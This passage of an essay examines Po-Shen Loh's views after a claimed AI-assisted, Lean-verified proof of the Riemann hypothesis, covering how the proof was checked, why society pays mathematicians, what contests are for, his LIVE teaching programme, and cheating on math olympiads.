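and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum itself makes no sense. The hypothesis is that every zero of this function, apart from a well-understood "trivial" family, has real part 1/2. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. There are 78,498 primes below one million, for example, and the standard estimate is too high by about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to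 x never grows much faster than the square root of x, which here is 1,000.

Alpöge supplied the guiding idea, an analogy with an argument that Sergei Stepanov used on a related, easier problem. Claude then worked out much of the technical argument, including steps that astonished Alpöge. Their timeline begins on 6 October, about six weeks before the announcement. Litt was right that IMO scores alone gave no good reason to expect this. But the longer time that research takes compared with contests, his main reason for caution, was a much smaller obstacle than it looked, at least for an AI system working with an expert.

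### Was Loh's forecast made in advance?

In his interview with Liu, which appeared six days after the announcement, Loh said that the proof did not surprise him. The 2024 problems were new, so when AI reached a silver-medal score on them, he realised that it could go beyond the approaches people had already thought of. He thought it was then only a matter of time before AI could do research, and he had known that it would prove something like the Riemann hypothesis after a while. He was curious whether Alpöge would now receive a Fields Medal.

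Loh made this claim after the event. The surviving quotations from his July 2024 post contain no forecast about research and do not mention the Riemann hypothesis or any other open problem. He may well have already held this view. He later told EO, before the proof, that AI's creativity could probably surpass people's, which lends some support to that possibility.

"A matter of time" is also a forecast that is hard to prove wrong, because it sets no date. Litt named specific obstacles, so readers can check which ones AI has overcome. Loh reasoned directly from unfamiliar contest problems to research, without explaining how AI would get from proofs of a few pages to extremely long ones. He was right about where AI was heading, but the 2024 scores were not sufficient evidence for it.

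### Checking 17 million lines

Loh told Liu that he had downloaded the proof immediately but had not read it line by line. Doing so would have been hard, because Alpöge released it as a Lean program of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no mathematical paper. Loh was inclined to believe that the proof was correct because other mathematicians had used a great deal of computing to verify it.

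Loh did raise one doubt about checking by machine, which was that the chip might be faulty. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to certain divisions. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, an affected chip gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Loh said the advantage of formal proof is that it makes checking quicker and easier, and he did not mean his doubt as an argument against it.

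The Pentium case is a good one to worry about because the fault was in the design. Every affected chip made the same error, so repeating the calculation on another chip of that kind would not have exposed it. The remedy is to use different machines and different programs, which is what mathematicians did. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes his own checks at the University of Waterloo:

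1. He compiled all the files.
2. He listed the axioms that the final theorems depend on, and found only Lean's three standard ones.
3. He ran every file again through Lean's kernel, the small core program that decides whether a step is valid.
4. He had nanoda, a kernel that other people wrote independently, check the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the result rests.

None of these found an error. Andrew Sutherland at MIT and others ran their own checks elsewhere. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of only about 76,000 lines, and six different kernels accepted it. A hardware fault would have had to cause all of these runs to wrongly accept the result. Lean's kernel also works with symbols and whole numbers, not the decimal division that the Pentium got wrong.

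A bigger risk with formal proofs is that the statement in Lean might not mean what people think. No kernel can detect that, so Rubinstein also published the five final theorems as they stand in Lean and explained why they express the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation. A mathematician can read these five statements, though the full 17 million lines are too long for anyone to read.

### Why pay mathematicians?

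Loh was more interested in what the proof meant for his profession. When Liu asked about its effect on mathematical research, he asked in return why society should pay mathematicians to think about such problems.

Loh said the old argument for paying mathematicians was that some problems were so hard that only a few highly trained people could solve them. If AI can solve those problems too, and perhaps better, mathematicians can no longer ask for support on the grounds that they are cleverer than everyone else. He compared them to the people who made a living clearing horse manure from the streets until cars replaced the horses. He thinks the pressure to justify their work is healthy, and that every profession should have to explain what it does for others.

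Loh expects mathematicians and AI to keep producing major results together. In Yicai Global's *All Sectors Must Explain Their Existence and Value to Society* (2026), he says many mathematicians dislike this prospect and warns that research may turn into "constantly asking AI questions" and lose the joy of exploring in person. That would be a loss for mathematicians, but by Loh's standard it doesn't give anyone else a reason to pay them.

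One possible answer is that mathematicians do more than solve hard problems. They also want to understand why a result is true, and they cannot learn that from a proof nobody can read, even if it is correct.

The Riemann hypothesis is a good example of the difference. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof for human readers. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still assumes thirteen of the main ingredients without fully proving them. So mathematicians knew the Riemann hypothesis was true well before they had a complete account of why, and somebody has to produce that account.

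This only partly answers Loh. Rubinstein wrote his guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, and Claude helped shorten the Lean proof to less than a hundredth of its original length in five days, so explanation may not stay scarce for long either. Somebody also has to do the understanding. If only a few specialists in number theory ever do, the people who pay their salaries can still ask what they are getting, unless that understanding reaches them through teaching, applications, or experts who can tell them when to trust an AI system's mathematics.

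## What Loh thinks mathematics competitions are for

Teenagers have less reason to spend years practising hard problems if AI gives society less reason to pay people for solving them. Liu raised this in the November 2026 interview, asking Loh why a young person should spend ten years or more becoming a good mathematician, and how useful contests still are for identifying talent. Loh replied that ten years ago he was already telling people not to enter contests to prove themselves more capable than others. He no longer remembers which of his students ranked first or second.

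Loh thinks contests are for finding young people who love thinking and introducing them to each other, so that they may later work together on harder and more meaningful problems. He doesn't want a medal to be a way to get into a university or get a job. He said too many people waste their time trying to show that they are a better "machine". Anyone whose only advantage is doing standard tasks better than other people now has to compete with AI as well.

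He also gave Liu a practical reason. Some of his former students now run technology companies in Silicon Valley, and he thinks those who thought clearly and enjoyed working with others were the most likely to do influential work. Students who only wanted to win may suit a specialist job, but not necessarily leading a team or starting a company. In the EO interview, according to Weaving Words, he said that highly competitive Olympiad students often graduated depressed and directionless, because people who live to outdo others are never satisfied. These are a coach's impressions, unsupported by figures. Contests had also already selected nearly all the students he is comparing, so his experience is weak evidence of how contest winners differ from everyone else.

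### Did he say so ten years ago?

*Coaching More than Math*, a Carnegie Mellon article by Duffy from late 2016, introduces Loh as a coach who doesn't care whether his team wins. He said he focused on the "20- to 30-year trajectory" of his students, and that making a test score the ultimate goal was too high-stakes and too focused on the individual. When he took the job in 2013, he warned the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs the US contests, that the team would probably do worse under him. He told Quanta Magazine in 2021 that he aimed to maximise the number of students he would read about in The New York Times in 20 years.

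Loh's actions as coach are better evidence of what he thinks competitions are for than his statements. At the national training camp, he ran evening seminars on subjects that never come up at the IMO, such as quantum algorithms for factoring numbers. He also invited students from other countries to train with the Americans, at no cost to them, which a coach who cared mainly about the ranking would not do. In a 2016 HuffPost interview, *When Math And Creativity Combine*, he said that 10 of that year's 44 IMO gold medallists had attended the camp, including some from Singapore and Canada. He told Quanta Magazine that "we bring the IMO to 60 people", although the six team members had been selected by exam before the camp began and the other students there had no place left to compete for.

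Loh was not always so indifferent to results. After the 2015 victory he told NPR, in WFDD's *They're No. 1*, that the Olympiad had "been able to prove" that the top Americans were at the level of other countries' best. In the HuffPost interview he said the wins demonstrated the value of his long-term, collaborative approach. He later credited the students instead, saying in the Mathematical Association of America's *Going Beyond Borders with Mathematics* that they won because they were good, not because he had taught them anything. Still, the 2015 remark was about countries, unlike his advice to Liu, which was about individuals. According to the same profile, after his daughter's contests he asked her only whether she had met anyone new and had a way to keep in touch.

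Loh held this view before any AI system could solve an IMO problem, and AI has since given him another argument for it.

### Inventing methods and grading answers

Loh's advice on preparation follows from his account of how the coaches keep familiar problems out of the IMO. Test-preparation companies do the opposite by showing students every type of question until nothing surprises them. Loh told the MAA that some parents even hope their children won't have to think during the test. A student who prepares this way may get a higher score, but practices recall instead of invention.

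A puzzle from Loh's childhood, making four triangles from six toothpicks, illustrates the difference. It seems impossible on a flat table, but the toothpicks can form the edges of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Someone who has heard the answer can repeat it in seconds, but anyone else must notice that the triangles don't have to lie flat, and that is the only part worth practising. Loh's father gave him problems like this, and he spent about half an hour on each. He says this horrifies parents who believe in drilling, because a child could have learned the standard method in that time. He replies that the half hour teaches the brain "to come up with new ideas".

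Loh judges students by the same test he applied to AI in 2024. He told an audience at Milton Academy, a school in Massachusetts, that if you can solve a problem because you saw it before, "it doesn't count". By that standard, a heavily drilled contestant is more like the ChatGPT he described in his 2023 talks than the AI systems that later impressed him.

The EO interview adds a second skill. People used to go to school to learn how to do the homework, Loh said, but now "everyone needs to learn how to grade the homework". By grading he means judging whether an answer is any good, whoever or whatever produced it. A puzzle he used in 2016 shows what this involves. It asks how high the liquid stands in a half-full martini glass, which is shaped like a cone, and the most common answer is 67% of the way up. A grader who knows that the volume of liquid in a cone grows with the cube of its height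 can check this:

0.67³ ≈ 0.30.

The glass is less than a third full, so the answer is wrong. The right height is the cube root of 1/2, about 79%. Here the grader can reject the plausible answer in one line without finding the right one.

Most grading is harder than that, and people usually learn it by doing the homework. Loh seems to agree, since he wants students to write their own essays. He says using AI for writing homework is like driving a mile for exercise. He doesn't object to adults using it at work, where the result matters more than the practice.

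Grading can be automated too, and Lean already does most of it for formal proofs. Loh's advice is most convincing outside mathematics, where an answer can be fluent but one-sided and no program can verify it.

### High school students as teachers

Loh has built a business around these ideas. His company runs LIVE, an online programme in which high school and university students who are good at mathematics stream lessons to groups of middle school students. According to *Casting Call*, LIVE's recruiting page, the teachers must be at least 14 and are paid. They work in pairs and change partners every month or two so that they make friends across the country. Professional actors coach them in improvisation, which Loh thinks helps mathematicians speak clearly and respond to other people.

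Applicants must be able to solve and explain middle school contest problems on the spot, but the page also lists commitment, communication and cooperation as key factors. Loh told Liu that he looks for students who enjoy thinking and helping others, and that he relies on interviews and on knowing students for a long time because it is hard to tell from an exam whether someone is altruistic.

Liu doubts that this kind of selection can spread widely. In the EO interview, Loh imagined 100,000 high school students teaching about a million younger ones. If each interview took half an hour and every candidate passed, that would be 50,000 hours of interviewing, or about 25 people working full time for a year, which a large organisation could manage. Getting to know every candidate over a long period would be harder, and so would judging them consistently, because hundreds of interviewers would have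 to agree on what kindness looks like. If a place in the programme became valuable to university applicants, tutors would also coach them to seem kind.

Germany's national mathematics contest uses interviews more modestly. The Bavarian government's *Die Rechnung beim Bundeswettberb Mathematik 2025 ging vollkommen auf* (2026) reports that the contest's 17 winners came from about 1,400 entrants and had to convince an expert jury in a final interview. Written rounds have removed most of the candidates by then, and the jury judges the remaining candidates' mathematics, which is easier to assess than their character.

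Loh also has a financial interest in his advice. *Hiring*, another page of Po-Shen Loh's LIVE, says that families normally buy the classes "as a premium service", although scholarship students attend free, and LIVE values a one-hour trial class at $22. A parent who accepts that drilling is harmful and that children should learn from friendly older students is a likely customer. Loh's 2016 remarks predate LIVE, which somewhat weakens the suspicion that he shaped his views to fit the product. The curriculum is more awkward for him, because LIVE says it designed the courses to align with MATHCOUNTS, the AMC 8 and other prestigious middle school contests. Loh can reply that contest topics are good material for inventing methods, but many parents will surely pay for the lessons in the hope of a better score.

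### Selection under pressure from AI

Loh values contests least as a way to select the best students, and AI has damaged that use the most. The extent of the damage depends on whether anyone supervises the contestants and whether the questions stay secret.

In *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, Bradford (2026), a high school student in New York, writes that AI has had little or no effect on performance at supervised contests. His main example of harm is the Repêchage, a take-home exam that gave Canadian students a second chance to qualify for their national olympiad. He writes that in its last year students needed a perfect score to advance, and that the organisers ended it because of concerns about cheating.

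The official record contradicts the first claim and does not support the second. Contestants had a week to solve about eight problems, and the Canadian Mathematical Society (2026) gives the minimum score for an invitation as 81%, up from 71% in 2025. The median rose from 55% to 63%. Help from AI or easier problems could explain the increase. In its notice ending the contest, the society says it will invite more students directly from an earlier round, which also lets it hold the olympiad before the spring holidays. The notice does not mention AI or cheating, though either may have played a part. USAMTS's *Problems for Year 38 (2026-2027)* (2026) shows that an American take-home contest, with three rounds of five problems, is still running.

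Cheating has occurred even in supervised contests. American students qualify for the national olympiad, the USAMO, through the AMC, a multiple-choice test that they usually sit at school, and then a harder exam called the AIME. *Losing Meaning*, an investigation by the Seattle school newspaper Tatler, reports that more than 250 students earned perfect scores on the 2025 AMC 12A, compared with a previous record of 46. Sellers had obtained the questions early and were offering the answers online. The MAA sets the qualifying score by percentile, so each student who buys answers can push an honest student below the cutoff. The MAA told Tatler that it had confirmed violations and banned some contestants for life.

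AI is only part of the cause of the cheating. Thousands of students had already seen leaked papers in 2023, when AI was much worse at mathematics. *In a Top Math Contest, the Cheaters Are Winning* (Javeri, 2026) describes copies of the 2025 papers being sold openly before the exam. With AI, a thief no longer needs a strong mathematician to work out the answers, and can sell them with the questions almost at once.

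The organisers of the 2026 USAMO responded with much stricter security. The Washington State site had metal detectors and about one supervisor for every four students. The site director told Tatler that some students stayed away when they realised they couldn't cheat, and that he knew of no cheating there. At sites without detectors, students hid phones in bathrooms and watches in their sleeves. So an exam can still rank students when AI can solve every problem on it, if someone pays for the supervision.

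Manish Mishra, who co-founded a mathematics school in California, wants to defend the ranking more vigorously than Loh does. In El Estoque's *Allegations of cheating cast doubt on the integrity of elite academic olympiads* (2026), he calls for the MAA to publish its cut-offs and every USAMO qualifier's name and score, because cheats would not want their zeros published. This could also shame honest students, since someone can do well on answer-only tests and still fail to complete a single proof.

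Mishra makes a better point when he asks whether the MAA wants to promote mathematics or only to choose six people for the IMO. If it wants to promote mathematics, he says, honest results matter even more, because he has seen many students lose interest when others cheat. This is a difficulty for Loh, because students may come for the ranking and only later discover that they like the thinking and the company.

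The participation figures are inconclusive. The University of Waterloo withheld the results of its 2025 coding contest over suspected AI cheating (Look, 2025, *University of Waterloo withholds prestigious coding competition results over suspected AI cheating*). The next year, entries for the senior paper fell from 3,947 to 2,439, according to *Math Contests in Decline?* (michael-hldr, 2026). But the same analysis finds that entries for the AMC 12 fell only about 5%, and entries for the AMC 10, which is for younger students, grew.

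### Training and friendship

AI's effect on training depends mostly on when a student turns to it. Bradford says many contestants use it like a search engine when they are stuck or when an old problem has no published solution. He once spent about forty minutes solving a problem he had made up, then gave it to GPT-6, which found a much cleaner solution in about three minutes. He could appreciate the difference because he had already done the work. A student who asks after three minutes gets the same solution but misses the half hour of thinking that Loh considers the point of the exercise. Among the people he knows, Bradford has seen no great improvement in students' abilities from AI.

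The social side of contests has suffered least. In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), a volunteer who helped set and grade that year's problems, describes meeting friends from more than ten years earlier. The volunteer's complaint is about AI companies, one of which announced its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. At the dinner that followed, employees of another company asked graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot. This took attention away from the students but did not stop them from meeting each other.

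Cheating is a bigger threat to Loh's plans for bringing students together, because students qualify to meet through exams. The training camp he ran had about 60 American places, which students earned through the same series of contests that the leaks have damaged. Evan Chen, the former gold medallist who evaluated AlphaGeometry's proofs, is trying another way to admit students. Writing as vEnhance (2026) in *American Masters in Mathematics 2026*, he called AMC and AIME scores "almost worthless now" and announced a new contest in Denver with 4.5 hours of proof-writing and 15 to 20 hours of other events. This format is close to what Loh says contests are for. But Chen expected that he might have more applicants than places, and because he had no scores he could trust, he asked applicants to fill in a seven-page form.
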